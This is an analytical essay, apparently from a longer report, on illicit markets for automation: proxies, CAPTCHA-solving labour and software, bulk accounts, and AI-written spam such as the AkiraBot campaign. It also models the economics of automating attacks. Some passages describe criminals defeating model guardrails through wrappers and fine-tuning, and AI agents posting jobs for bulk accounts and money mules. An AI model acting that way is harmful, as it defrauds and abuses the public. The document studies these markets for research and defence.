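# Illicit markets and the spread of AI capabilities outside oversight

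## The illicit trade in automation and who can see it

Illicit markets in automation supply spammers, fraudsters and other abusers of online services with tools and labour that let one person act as thousands. A market counts as illicit if its customers mostly use the product for crime or for abuse of online services, even where selling it is legal. These customers buy internet addresses, ready-made accounts, answers to the puzzles that websites set to keep programs out and, more recently, text from AI models. Early spammers had to do nearly everything themselves. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, lists sending the email, collecting addresses, building the shop, storing the goods, taking payment and answering customers. The same scam may now involve a dozen parties, each selling one piece of it.

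AI researchers work on many of the programs these buyers want, such as ones that read distorted text, write fluent prose or pass for a person. It is hard to tell whether the buyers' money has ever funded the creation of such a program or only the misuse of existing ones, partly because much of the trade leaves no record with an AI company or a regulator.

### The supply chain of one spam campaign

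*AkiraBot*, the security company SentinelOne's analysis of a spammer's own files, describes one campaign in unusual detail. By September 2024, a program was posting advertisements in the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites, offering to raise the sites' search rankings. Its logs list more than 420,000 targeted domains and at least 80,000 successes.

A website can block an internet address that sends it thousands of messages, so spammers rent proxies, which relay their traffic through other people's addresses. Every version of AkiraBot used a company called SmartProxy, which markets itself mainly to advertisers and seems to operate legally. SentinelOne notes that criminals also like it but does not show that they make up most of its customers, so SmartProxy may not belong to an illicit market. NetNut is a clearer case. According to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut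 Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026), its customers used it predominantly for abusive traffic, and security firms traced its addresses to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of at least two million machines. This step is fully automated, and the people involved are mostly the owners of smart televisions and streaming boxes, who do not know they are taking part.

AkiraBot next had to get past CAPTCHAs, tests that websites use to tell people from programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart" (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, *reCAPTCHA*). AkiraBot first tried to look like an ordinary visitor's browser. When that was not enough, it used one of several solving services, which sell CAPTCHA answers in bulk. Krebs on Security (2012) described one such service. Customers sent their puzzles to a site called Antigate, which passed them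 to workers at a sister site, KolotiBablo. Workers had less than ten seconds to type each answer, which went straight back to the customer's program. According to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), KolotiBablo was still in business in 2026, in a market that charges $1 to $4 per thousand answers. Software that solves CAPTCHAs without a person can be sold through the same kind of interface, and customers do not need to know which they are using. SentinelOne does not say whether AkiraBot's suppliers used people or software.

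AkiraBot mostly didn't need accounts, because anyone can send a message through a contact form, but a campaign on a social network needs thousands of them. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a seller of fake handbags on Twitter buys accounts from a merchant, who has in turn bought proxies, CAPTCHA answers and phone numbers. It can be hard to tell whether people or programs create the accounts. For *Dirty Jobs*, a study of the freelance site Freelancer.com with data up to 2011, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues bought 500 email accounts from one supplier and found that they had been registered an average of 2.8 seconds apart. Either software or several teams typing in parallel could have done this. The researchers suspected software because they knew of a working solver for that email provider's CAPTCHA. But the supplier was also hiring freelancers to open accounts on other services, at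 $10 to $20 per thousand.

Phone verification makes bulk account creation depend on people and physical objects again, because somebody has to obtain the SIM cards. Thomas and colleagues estimate that it raised the price of Google accounts from about $30 to as much as $500 per thousand, before merchants found cheaper foreign cards.

The message used to be either a fixed template, which filters catch easily, or the work of a low-paid writer. Buyers on Freelancer.com offered $2 to $4 for an article of a few hundred words, and article writing was the largest category of abusive job on the site. Even before language models, "spinning" programs automated some of this work by swapping words and phrases in a template to produce many versions of one text. AkiraBot instead gave a language model a template and some text from the target's website, and the model returned a message that mentioned what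 the business did. No two messages were alike, so filters had no fixed wording to match.

The spammer then has to get paid. AkiraBot's messages promoted a search-ranking scheme that, according to 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam*, was a scam costing about $30 a month. Spammers with nothing of their own to sell can join an affiliate programme, which runs the shop, charges the card, ships the goods and pays them 30 to 50 percent of each sale. Most of this is ordinary payment software. Stolen money, however, often has to pass through "mules", people who receive funds or parcels and send them on.

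AI agents can also hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace where they can do so, and counts eight postings that asked for accounts in bulk. One poster offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, which the researchers interpreted as recruitment of money mules. Human customers also post on the site, so not every such offer came from an AI agent.

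### Models and crimes for hire

AkiraBot's operator used GPT-4o mini, a model hosted by OpenAI, to write the bot's messages. Users reach a hosted model through the provider's servers, where the provider can log requests and refuse them. Guardrails, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, probably had little to detect, because the bot's standing instruction asked for marketing messages and one polite message to one shop is harmless. The abuse was in sending such messages to hundreds of thousands of sites.

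People can use an open-weight model without going through a provider. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run the model privately and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light fine-tuning method, works on consumer-grade machines. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a study of online child-abuse communities whose members retrain models this way, both to suit their purposes and to get around restrictions.

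People who can't do any of this themselves can buy a wrapper, a product that resells access to someone else's model under a new name. The number of products on sale is therefore a poor guide to the number of models behind them. Hughes and colleagues summarise a 2023 study in which Lin and colleagues examined 212 services selling models with their guardrails defeated and found eight back ends.

A wrapper sold to criminals is one form of crime-as-a-service, the sale of ready-made criminal tools or tasks to buyers who could not build or do them themselves. According to Hughes and colleagues, criminal tools were hard to use, so their makers earned a second income by helping customers set them up, and eventually it was more profitable to keep the tools and sell access with support included. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues write that outsourcing lowers the barrier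 for newcomers. The outsourced parts can include a hosted AI model. In a suit covered by Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites*, Google alleges that a Chinese group used its Gemini model and other AI tools in a "plug-and-play" kit for building scam websites. Google says there were over 100,000 victims.

### Three meanings of "outside oversight"

Someone who worries about AI capabilities spreading outside oversight may have any of three things in mind, and they come apart in practice.

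Some of this activity never appears in provider logs, an AI company's records of who used its service and for what. A CAPTCHA that a worker in Pakistan solves by eye leaves no trace with any AI company, and neither does text from an open-weight model on a spammer's own computer. The target website's logs reveal little more. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who worked on *Dirty Jobs*, explained in a comment under the 2012 article at Krebs on Security that a solving service's addresses never appear in a site's logs, because the service gives the answer to its customer, who submits it from other addresses. AkiraBot's text did pass through OpenAI's servers, but such records help only if someone notices them, and the campaign ran for months. When SentinelOne published its research, OpenAI announced that it had disabled the key (the credential that gave the bot access). Its statement does not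 make clear whether it had noticed anything earlier.

People who know about a capability may also have no legal duty to report it to a public authority. SentinelOne's account mentions no such duty. The security company chose to investigate and to tell OpenAI, which enforced its own policy against spam. Lawsuits make some cases public, but only when the victim chooses to sue. *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026) describes LinkedIn's complaint that two software companies, ProAPIs and Netswift, had created millions of fake accounts to copy its members' profiles. LinkedIn was already blocking the accounts within hours of their creation, but the public learned of them only from the complaint.

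The remaining sense is absence from published research. Thomas and colleagues knew of no studies of black-market proxies when they wrote, and found it unclear how thieves turn stolen cards into cash. Seven of the eleven estimates of criminal revenue they collected came from law enforcement, and the methods behind those seven are unknown. They also warn that researchers mostly see criminals who talk on forums, and mostly Russian and Eastern European ones. There is even less research on criminals' use of generative AI. Hughes and colleagues found only three earlier studies that used data from forums.

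A tool may be hidden in one of these senses and public in another. Antigate advertised its price, the size of its workforce and the countries its workers came from. Spammers' forums recommended it, although its operators said they did not condone spam, and academics measured its speed and quality. But an AI company might never have found it by searching its own logs. NetNut had a public website and belonged to Alarum Technologies, whose shares trade on Nasdaq, but the source of its addresses became known only when security firms traced them. A privately fine-tuned model could be hidden in all three senses, at least until the police seize the computer or somebody leaks the files.

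### Invention, adaptation and diffusion

Illicit demand could affect AI in three ways. It could lead to a new capability (invention), fit an existing capability to a new use (adaptation), or spread a capability to more users (diffusion). All three could occur in different tools, or in one tool at different times.

The case for invention dates back to the formal theory of the CAPTCHA. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues proposed building the tests on problems that AI researchers agree are hard, so that any program with a high success rate would have solved the underlying problem. They expected this to induce security researchers, and "otherwise malicious programmers", to advance the field. A test would keep programs out until someone broke it, which would itself be a useful advance in AI.

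Solving services create a third outcome, in which a spammer pays workers to pass the test and the AI problem stays unsolved. Demand for answers therefore becomes demand for AI only when software is cheaper than workers. The break-even volume is the number of correct answers above which building a solver costs less than paying people. Even then, a successful solver need not be an advance in AI. Von Ahn and colleagues required a test's workings to be public because a program that merely learned its secrets could beat it without advancing the state of the art. By the same reasoning, a solver that exploits a quirk in one website's puzzle adds nothing of general use.

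Researchers who study criminals directly doubt that they invent much. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, argue that very few people in cybercrime have the skills, resources and support to find new methods of attack. Hughes and colleagues agree, adding that the underground lacks research funding and equipment, and that its talent is for applying other people's technology. Ben Collier is an author of both papers, so the two judgements are not independent. Thomas and colleagues credit the underground economy with rapid innovation, but their examples are business ideas such as ransomware and fake antivirus software, which are consistent with the other two papers.

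AkiraBot looks like an adaptation of existing services. SentinelOne calls it "sophisticated compared to typical spam tools", but its operator rented the language model, the proxies and the CAPTCHA answers, and wrote code to join them together. Collier and Clayton also give reasons to discount the word "sophisticated", which victims use to excuse weak defences, police use to explain slow progress, and security companies use to sell products. The telephone company TalkTalk blamed increasingly sophisticated criminals for a 2015 breach, but teenagers had carried it out using a method that existed before they were born.

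Each claim needs different evidence. To show invention, a tool from a police seizure or a leak would have to do something that no published system could do at the time, which court records and laboratory tests can help to check. Seized code, forum discussions, investigations of working scams and AI companies' misuse reports can show adaptation, because researchers can see from them which parts came from elsewhere and what the criminals changed. Prices, customer numbers and the volume of spam and fraud that reaches its targets are useful for measuring diffusion. Economic theory predicts when each of the three would be profitable. A failure to find evidence is least informative about invention, since a group with a new capability would have good reason to keep it off the forums and out of the shops where researchers look.

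## Economic theory of when attackers automate

A spammer facing a CAPTCHA can pay people to solve it, pay for software that solves it, or leave the site alone. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study by some of the *Dirty Jobs* researchers, treats this as a question of cost. A CAPTCHA slightly reduces the attacker's profit on each account or post, and it works if no profit is left. For example, if solving a webmail account's CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent and each spam message earns $0.00001, the spammer must send about 100 messages to cover the cost, and loses money if the site closes the account sooner. The researchers warn that the revenue figure comes from a single study.

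### The break-even volume

Suppose a business needs N correct answers to one type of CAPTCHA. Workers charge h for each correct answer, so hiring them costs hN. A solver costs F to build. After that, each attempt costs c in computing time and internet addresses, and a fraction a of attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, the solver needs 1/a of them on average for each correct answer, and the total bill is F + (c/a)N. The two bills are equal at

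N = F / (h − c/a)

Beyond that volume, which takes the software N/a attempts to reach, the software is cheaper. If c/a is at least h, there is no break-even volume, because each answer from the software costs at least as much as one from a worker and no savings accrue to cover the cost of building it.

Motoyama and colleagues gave an example in which a solver costs $10,000 to build and is 30 percent accurate, while human labour costs 50 cents per thousand answers. They assumed that running the solver costs nothing. To break even, it would need to produce 20 million correct answers ($10,000 divided by $0.0005), which would take about 67 million attempts.

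Cheap labour weakens the case for software as much as a high development cost does. In 2007, advertisements for CAPTCHA workers offered as much as $10 per thousand, and at that rate the same solver would have paid for itself after one million answers. Recruiters then moved to countries with lower wages, which raised the break-even point twentyfold. Spammers had a much stronger reason to automate their writing. Buyers on Freelancer.com offered $2 to $4 an article, so a $10,000 program that wrote acceptable articles at negligible running cost would have paid for itself after at most 5,000 of them.

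If running costs are zero, accuracy changes the number of attempts but not N. In practice, running costs are above zero. The solver behind the 30 percent figure needed about 12 seconds per attempt on a laptop even at its faster setting, so 67 million attempts would take about 25 years of laptop time. Failed attempts also use up internet addresses, since many forums block an address after five to seven failures. With a limit of six, a solver that is right 30 percent of the time gets an average of 2.6 correct answers per address, and one that is right 90 percent of the time gets 54. Workers would supply 2.6 answers for about an eighth of a cent, so if a new address costs more than that, the 30 percent solver is more expensive than workers even without the cost of building it.

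The solver also has to reach the break-even volume before the site changes its test. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the whole paid-labour industry could handle roughly a million CAPTCHAs a day, across every type. At that rate, 20 million correct answers would take 20 days. A solver for one type would get only part of that demand, and with a quarter of it would need 80 days. The solver in their example attacked reCAPTCHA, a widely used service. A blog reported the solver's existence on 15 December 2009, and reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles by 24 January, 40 days later. To pay for itself in that time, the solver would have needed half a million correct answers a day. The owner of one solving service, whom the researchers call "Mr. E", told them that he had tried software, but that new solvers stopped working too quickly and it was "a big waste of time".

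A developer can spread the building cost over several customers. One quoted the researchers $6,500 for a reCAPTCHA solver that he remained free to sell to others (they did not buy it, so nobody knows whether it worked). But wide use shortens a solver's life, because a sudden change in the share of correct answers tells a site that software is at work. If a site changes its test every T days, each change requires a rebuild, and the business needs Q correct answers a day, then the solver pays only when

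Q(h − c/a) > F/T

The left side is the daily saving on labour, and the right side is the daily cost of rebuilding. This condition fits the pattern in 2010, when software survived on CAPTCHAs that never changed or changed slowly.

### Why CAPTCHAs reverse the usual arms race

Attackers usually have the easier job in a computer security arms race. A virus writer or spammer produces something new, and the defender has to recognise it, which is almost always harder. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the site produces new puzzles and the attacker has to recognise what is in them. According to Motoyama and colleagues, some well-run sites kept a replacement CAPTCHA ready to deploy as soon as they saw signs of a solver.

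Designers can still use this advantage against AI models. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) redesigned one picture puzzle to require precise positions and counting, and the success rate of leading models fell from over 95 percent to zero. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) introduced families of new puzzles, which people passed 98.8 percent of the time in an average of 31 seconds. The models mostly failed, and some spent between 16 and 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. Models released after these tests may be able to solve the puzzles.

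Changing the test does much less to stop hired workers than to stop automated solvers. In December 2009 Microsoft deployed Asirra, a test that asks users to pick out the cats among pictures of cats and dogs. Five weeks later the solving service DeCaptcher was selling answers to it at $4 per thousand, instead of its usual $2. No one had to build a new solver, because people can already tell cats from dogs. A site that changes its tests often therefore pushes attackers towards hiring people, and replacing puzzles quickly may have held back the research that the CAPTCHA's inventors hoped to provoke.

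The site is also limited in how it can change its puzzles, because every new one must be easy for ordinary visitors, and even simple puzzles drive some customers away. As models improve, fewer puzzles are easy for people but hard for machines.

### What free pretrained models change

A pretrained model reduces F because somebody else has already paid for most of the work. If building a solver cost $300, a purely hypothetical figure, and labour stayed at 50 cents per thousand, the break-even volume would fall from 20 million correct answers to 600,000. A business selling a million answers a day would reach that in under 15 hours, and a spammer who needs only 10,000 a day would reach it in two months. Even one large customer might therefore find a private solver worth building.

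Real costs may be of that order or lower. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, passed 92.6 percent of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions using free models that needed no further training and ran on a consumer laptop. They wrote the software with an AI coding assistant and labelled 1,000 puzzles by hand to choose and tune the models. This is days or weeks of work for two people, whereas the 2010 example assumed $10,000 of specialist programming.

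A model that can follow any instruction can also keep working for longer. An earlier reCAPTCHA solver that Sivakorn and Gottlieb discuss had learned 13 kinds of object, and its owner would have had to retrain it if Google had asked about a fourteenth, whereas a general model would need only the new object's name. So T rises while F falls, and a site has to change the structure of its puzzle, as Wang and colleagues did, to force attackers to rebuild their solvers.

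Hosted models have a different problem, the cost of each attempt. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite Halligan, a solver built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which handled 26 types of CAPTCHA with 60.7 percent accuracy at $0.024 per challenge. That makes c/a about 4 cents per correct answer, or $40 per thousand, while human services charge $1 to $4 per thousand. The denominator in the break-even formula is therefore negative, so Halligan would cost more than people at any volume. The price of an attempt would have to fall tenfold to match the most expensive human service and fortyfold to match the cheapest.

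Falls of that size have happened. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) reports that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. The paper is about extortion and other attacks on software users, which its authors thought models could already carry out, but probably not yet at a profit. They argue that once a model can do a job, its price determines whether criminals use it, and the same argument applies to CAPTCHAs.

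### Start-ups without investors

The break-even formula covers one task. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat criminals as entrepreneurs and describe six stages in the growth of a whole type of crime. A crime first needs preconditions, such as free online accounts that are worth something in bulk. Newcomers then face barriers to entry, such as the need for skills or equipment. Those who get in compete to find paths to scale, for example a service that any spam program can call automatically, but they run into bottlenecks. Growth continues only if defence is weak because defenders are absent, slow or frustrated. Eventually the crime reaches saturation, when criminals compete for the same victims, hijacked machines or customers.

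The stages help explain why automating one task may change very little. Someone paying $500 per thousand phone-verified Google accounts would save less than one percent with a perfect, free CAPTCHA solver, because CAPTCHA answers cost only a dollar or two per thousand. The bottleneck was the supply of phone numbers. But the same solver would remove the only barrier on a small forum that checks nothing else.

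Criminal entrepreneurs also can't raise venture capital to develop an idea or sell shares when it succeeds, so they must pay for new products out of their profits. A post about the paper on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". This shortage of capital favours labour even more than the formula implies. Somebody with $50 can buy answers today and stop tomorrow, but building a solver means paying all of F in advance, and the site's next update may make the solver worthless.

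Hughes and colleagues build on the six stages to explain why criminals seldom produce new technology. Criminal start-ups lack the institutions that shelter legitimate ones while they experiment, and news of what works spreads poorly among criminals. They lose some of their skilled people to arrest and others to jobs at legitimate technology companies. Most experiments fail before they grow, and those that succeed take a long time to mature. Criminals then tend to copy an early success instead of looking for the best method.

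The same conditions leave room for skilful implementation. In Collier and Clayton's scheme, new kinds of attack usually come from academics and security professionals, who publish them, or from states, which do not. Tool builders package known methods for sale. Entrepreneurs use the tools and are good at marketing, choosing victims and running a business. Few people who run criminal infrastructure can automate even routine administration. Those who can do so have such an advantage that they rent their systems to less skilled rivals and sign them up as affiliates. Criminals therefore have a strong incentive to automate dull work with technology that is already available.

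Jonathan Wilkins, for example, built his 2009 reCAPTCHA solver as a proof of concept, not to sell answers, and gave the San Diego researchers access to it. A criminal who obtained such a program would have avoided most of the cost of building it, because someone with other motives had already borne that cost.

Published methods spread faster when they are easier to use. Collier and Clayton contrast Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory that criminals have not used at any scale, with flaws such as Log4Shell, which was trivial to exploit and led to widespread attacks within hours. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues argue that even if a well-equipped team shows in the laboratory that an AI model can carry out an attack, criminals may still find ready-made scripts cheaper and better suited to their business.

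Under this formula, the CAPTCHA trade would fall far short of paying for frontier research, though a spammer could afford to fine-tune an existing model. If a new model cost $100 million to develop, again a hypothetical figure, and its only use was to replace workers at 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, it would need 200 billion correct answers to break even. At a million a day, that would take more than 500 years.

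That argument has two limits. Hughes and colleagues study only the cybercrime underground and leave out states and serious organised crime, which may have more money and patience. The formula also assumes that people can do the job. If no one can do it at any wage, a criminal would pay up to the value of the result for software, and that could be far more than the price of labour. If illicit demand has ever funded an invention in AI, the invention was more likely for a task people could not do than for CAPTCHA-solving.

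### Dishonest sellers

A criminal who decides to buy software has to find a seller who will deliver it. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, studied reports of underground trade in chat channels, where cheats known as "rippers" took payment and sent nothing or something worthless. They argue that these channels were a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market where only the seller knows the quality of the goods.

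Such a market can collapse even when every item has a willing buyer. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. A seller will sell an item of quality q for any price above q, and a buyer who could see its quality would pay up to 1.5q. At a price p, sellers offer only items of quality below p, whose average quality is p/2. Since buyers can't see the quality of each item, they will pay no more than 1.5 times p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody trades.

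Underground markets do not collapse completely, and Herley and Florêncio treat the remaining risk of being cheated as a tax on each purchase. In their example, a stolen card number sells for $3.50 and is worth $35 to a buyer if it works. Buyers who insist on doubling their money will pay that price only if 20 percent of the numbers are good, so rippers must account for the other 80 percent of offers. Out of 1,000 sales, honest sellers receive $700 and rippers $2,800. The inputs are guesses chosen to show the mechanism. None of the studies Herley and Florêncio reviewed had confirmed a completed sale.

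Software is especially prone to this problem because a buyer can't judge a program before paying, and it may contain hidden code. Researchers had already found phishing kits that secretly sent the stolen passwords back to the kit's author. If four in five sellers of CAPTCHA solvers were cheats too, a buyer would have to pay five times, on average, to get one that worked. The $10,000 solver would then cost $50,000, and its break-even volume would rise to 100 million correct answers.

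CAPTCHA answers are much safer to buy. Customers can see at once whether the target site accepts an answer, and they do not pay for wrong ones. In 2010 the smallest package at the cheapest services was 1,000 answers for about a dollar, so a dishonest service could steal very little before its customers left. This is another reason why hired labour beat software sold outright, and why software makers rent access by the answer or the month.

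Criminals can also avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with partners they trust. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected two tiers, with organised gangs making most of the money while newcomers and rippers filled the open channels. Later work supports the prediction about gangs. Lusthaus (2025, *Harvard National Security Journal*) describes groups that resemble firms and cites the ransomware gangs DarkSide and REvil as examples of successful large-scale cooperation. But open markets have improved since 2009, and some now run reputation systems and hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Campobasso, Rădulescu and Brons (2023) found that successful criminal forum markets were more alike than unsuccessful ones, which suggests that particular features make trade possible. An estimate of 80 percent cheats is probably too high for a well-run market today.

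Under this theory, an advertisement for a criminal AI tool shows that someone hopes to make money from it, but not that the tool works or that anyone has bought it.

### What each explanation predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations about prices, tools and timing, depending on what the buyers' money mostly pays for.

| Main effect of demand | Prices | Tools and timing |
|---|---|---|
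| Hired labour | Follow wages in the cheapest countries with internet access, and rise for unfamiliar tests | Answers take several seconds and slow down at busy hours; service resumes soon after a site changes its test |
| Adaptation | Can fall below wages for popular tests, while rare ones stay with workers | Solvers appear after a public model or method makes them cheap, and many fail when the test changes |
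| Diffusion | Fall as more sellers offer the same thing | Many products share a few underlying systems; buyers need less skill but gain no ability that experts lacked |
| Invention | Little open trade while the advantage lasts | A tool does something no published system could do at the time, against a target valuable and stable enough to repay the research |

One business can use both human labour and adapted software, and might send common puzzles to the software and the rest to people. Its customers would notice only the price, accuracy and delay.

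Price is the easiest of these signs to observe, and a very low price suggests that a service uses software, but a higher price does not show that it employs people. A worker who takes ten seconds per puzzle solves 360 an hour, which earns 18 cents at 50 cents per thousand. If a service charged 10 cents per thousand, its workers would earn less than 4 cents an hour, so it would more likely be using software. A price of $1 per thousand is consistent with either workers or software, because the owner of a cheap and accurate solver has no reason to charge much less than competitors who employ people.

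## Measurements of the CAPTCHA-solving market

To find out whether solving services use people or software, researchers have bought answers and timed them, written puzzles that only certain people could solve, and signed up as workers.

### Xrumer's turn to paid labour

Xrumer, a program that posts spam on internet forums, went on sale in 2006, and its author updated its CAPTCHA solvers as forums changed their CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues bought a copy for $540 and installed several brands of forum software to test it. They confirmed that version 5.0, released in October 2008, could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of four major brands. Forum developers soon responded with new versions of phpBB and vBulletin that had CAPTCHAs Xrumer could not solve. By June 2010, it could solve the standard CAPTCHA of only one major brand, Simple Machines Forum.

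Xrumer's solvers covered only a few kinds of CAPTCHA, but all except one answered correctly every time, in a second or less on a small, cheap laptop. The other was right 35 percent of the time and took six or seven seconds. Xrumer's author seems to have released a solver only if it was fast and accurate, and mostly avoided the harder CAPTCHAs of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

In August 2009 Xrumer's developer connected the program to two services that employed people, CaptchaBot and Antigate. The software could then solve the puzzles it recognised and send the rest to workers. Motoyama and colleagues took this as a sign that the developer could no longer satisfy customers by writing solvers. Later work on Xrumer went largely into finding the puzzle on a web page so that the program could pass it to a person. The developer also advertised a version that would solve reCAPTCHA, but kept postponing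 it.

Wages for solving CAPTCHAs had fallen by about 90% in the two years before Xrumer's author turned to people. The oldest advertisement for a CAPTCHA worker that the researchers found dates from September 2006, and it drew bids of about $10 per thousand puzzles. Some advertisements still offered that much in 2007, but a typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008 and $1 by mid-2009. In December 2009 the job site typethat.biz cut its workers' pay from $1 to 75 cents, telling them that it was losing puzzles to cheaper services. Some workers were earning 50 cents by 2010.

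Software also did badly on harder puzzles. Jonathan Wilkins's reCAPTCHA solver achieved its 30 percent success rate on 100 puzzles from early 2008. On 100 puzzles from late 2009, after reCAPTCHA had changed its design, the solver succeeded on 18 percent, while people solved 75 to 90 percent. The samples are small, but the gap between the program and people is too wide to be due to chance. The program also took 105 seconds per puzzle at its default setting.

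### Eight services and their workers

Motoyama and colleagues then became customers of eight solving services. Between September 2009 and February 2010, they sent each service a puzzle every five minutes, using puzzles from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA. They had no answer key, so they treated the services' most common answer as correct. When they checked 1,025 puzzles by hand, they found that this answer was wrong about 8 percent of the time.

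Seven of the eight services answered 86 to 89 percent of puzzles correctly, and BypassCaptcha answered about 80 percent. The median answer took 14 seconds. Prices ranged from $1 per thousand at Antigate and CaptchaBot to $20 at ImageToText, but higher prices did not reliably buy better service. BypassCaptcha charged $6.50 and made the most mistakes. Antigate was one of the two fastest services, although the researchers had offered it $2 instead of $1 to get priority.

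Some services could charge more because they were built into spam programs. Users of SENuke, which spams blogs and forums, paid one of two such services about $7 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and users of GYC Automator, which opens webmail accounts in bulk, paid over $20. These deals also gave the programs' makers a continuing income. An independent developer then wrote a plug-in that connected GYC Automator to DeCaptcher, which charged $2 per thousand, and this started a lasting dispute with the program's seller. "Mr. E", the service owner who had dismissed software as a waste of time, got most of his revenue through such partners. He said half his revenue was profit and a tenth went on servers and bandwidth, which left about 40 percent for workers and partners.

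The researchers used puzzles to find out who was solving the CAPTCHAs. One set spelled out digits in 21 languages, and workers had to enter the numerals. Five of the six services still open solved between 27 and 69 percent of the puzzles in simplified Chinese, whereas random guessing would succeed about once in 500 attempts. ImageToText's workers solved two in Klingon, an invented language, perhaps by working out the pattern. The researchers also asked workers for the current time. Most copied out the question, but 78 percent of the 1,583 who gave a recognisable time were in the time zone that covers China.

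Other evidence also suggested that people were solving the CAPTCHAs. Answers from Antigate and DeCaptcher took about five seconds longer at busy times of day. When the researchers submitted their own version of Asirra, the cat-and-dog test, ImageToText solved 40 percent over 12 days and improved as its workers got used to it. A few results remain unexplained, including the correct answers that Antigate sometimes returned within a few seconds. The researchers established only that Antigate was not reusing stored answers.

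The researchers also took jobs at KolotiBablo, which supplied Antigate, and PixProfit, which supplied DeCaptcher. To avoid solving puzzles for spammers, they sent each puzzle back to the same service as paying customers and handed in the answer they received. KolotiBablo paid 50 to 75 cents per thousand and PixProfit paid $1. KolotiBablo's 100 best-paid workers averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009, but only $47 one month later, after the site had cut its bonuses. The researchers compared these earnings to those of low-paid textile workers in Asia.

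Demand was highly concentrated on a few targets. Of 28,166 puzzles that PixProfit sent the researchers, 81 percent came from Microsoft or reCAPTCHA. At KolotiBablo, Microsoft and the Russian social network VKontakte accounted for almost half. In 2010, a single automated solver could therefore have taken over much of a service's work if it was accurate enough and kept working after redesigns.

Finally, the researchers flooded five of the services with puzzles to measure their capacity. Antigate solved 27 to 41 per second without reaching its limit, which implies at least 400 to 500 workers. DeCaptcher and CaptchaBot each solved about 15 per second, with perhaps 130 to 200 workers each. If all five had worked around the clock at their highest measured rates and charged their list prices, they would have earned about $14,000 a day, or $5 million a year. Real sales were probably much lower, because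 those rates amount to seven million puzzles a day, and the researchers roughly estimated that the whole industry solved one million.

### Estimates of the market's size

*Towards Understanding the Security of Modern Image Captchas and Underground Captcha-Solving Services* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) counted 152 solving services worldwide. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the services Weng's team tested solved 80 to 95 percent of picture puzzles. The count may overstate the number of independent suppliers, because some services resell others' work. In 2010, for example, BeatCaptchas returned error messages identical to DeCaptcher's.

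An estimate attributed to the 2019 survey gives each service about 3,000 workers and revenue of $1 million a day. These figures can't both be right if workers produced the answers. At $1 per thousand, $1 million buys a billion answers, or 333,000 per worker per day. Someone who took ten seconds per puzzle could solve only 8,640 in 24 hours. Even at $4 per thousand, each worker would have to solve 83,000 a day.

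Software could produce answers at that rate, but the total would still be implausible. Revenue of $1 million a day at each of 152 services comes to about $55 billion a year. At $1 per thousand answers, the services would be selling 152 billion answers a day, or about 19 for every person on Earth.

A mix-up of currencies would not explain this, because even if the figure were in Chinese yuan, at roughly seven to the dollar, each worker would need to solve almost 50,000 puzzles a day. Someone may have applied the revenue of one exceptional company to all 152, or mistaken the total for the whole market for an average. The million may also refer to puzzles, not dollars. In that case each of the 3,000 workers would solve 333 a day, in less than an hour, and the service would take in $1,000 a day. This is only a guess, but it would make the two numbers compatible and put the combined revenue of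 all 152 services at about $55 million a year.

*Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a later estimate of $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year. This covers everything a spammer buys to open fake accounts, including phone numbers and proxies, although *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the size of the market for solving services. Gao's team added up the prices of one text-message code, one CAPTCHA answer and one internet address, then multiplied the sum by 310,000 new phone numbers a day and by 2.5 accounts per number.

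The same figures also give the CAPTCHA share. The team's inputs imply 775,000 registrations a day. The CAPTCHA share would be about $420,000 a year at their lowest price for an answer, $0.0015, and $85 million at their highest, $0.30. But $0.30 per answer is $300 per thousand, 60 times the $5 maximum in Ousat's 2026 list. At $5 per thousand, the share would be about $1.4 million a year.

Gao and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they could not find every supplier. It also leaves out CAPTCHAs that protect logins, ticket sales and other pages. But some of their inputs may be too high. The 310,000 new phone numbers are the sum of the daily additions at 26 suppliers. Three of those suppliers each had about 1.45 million numbers in stock, so they may share one pool, and the sum may count some numbers more than once. The figure of 2.5 accounts per number comes from a check of just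 100 numbers.

These calculations suggest that solving services together earn between a few million and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $55 million, an average service would earn $365,000. If half of that were profit, as Mr. E said of his own business, its owner would have about $180,000 a year to invest. That might pay a programmer or two to adapt published computer vision methods, but it would not support a research laboratory. Revenue probably varies widely between services, so the largest could afford more.

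### Services that sell software's answers

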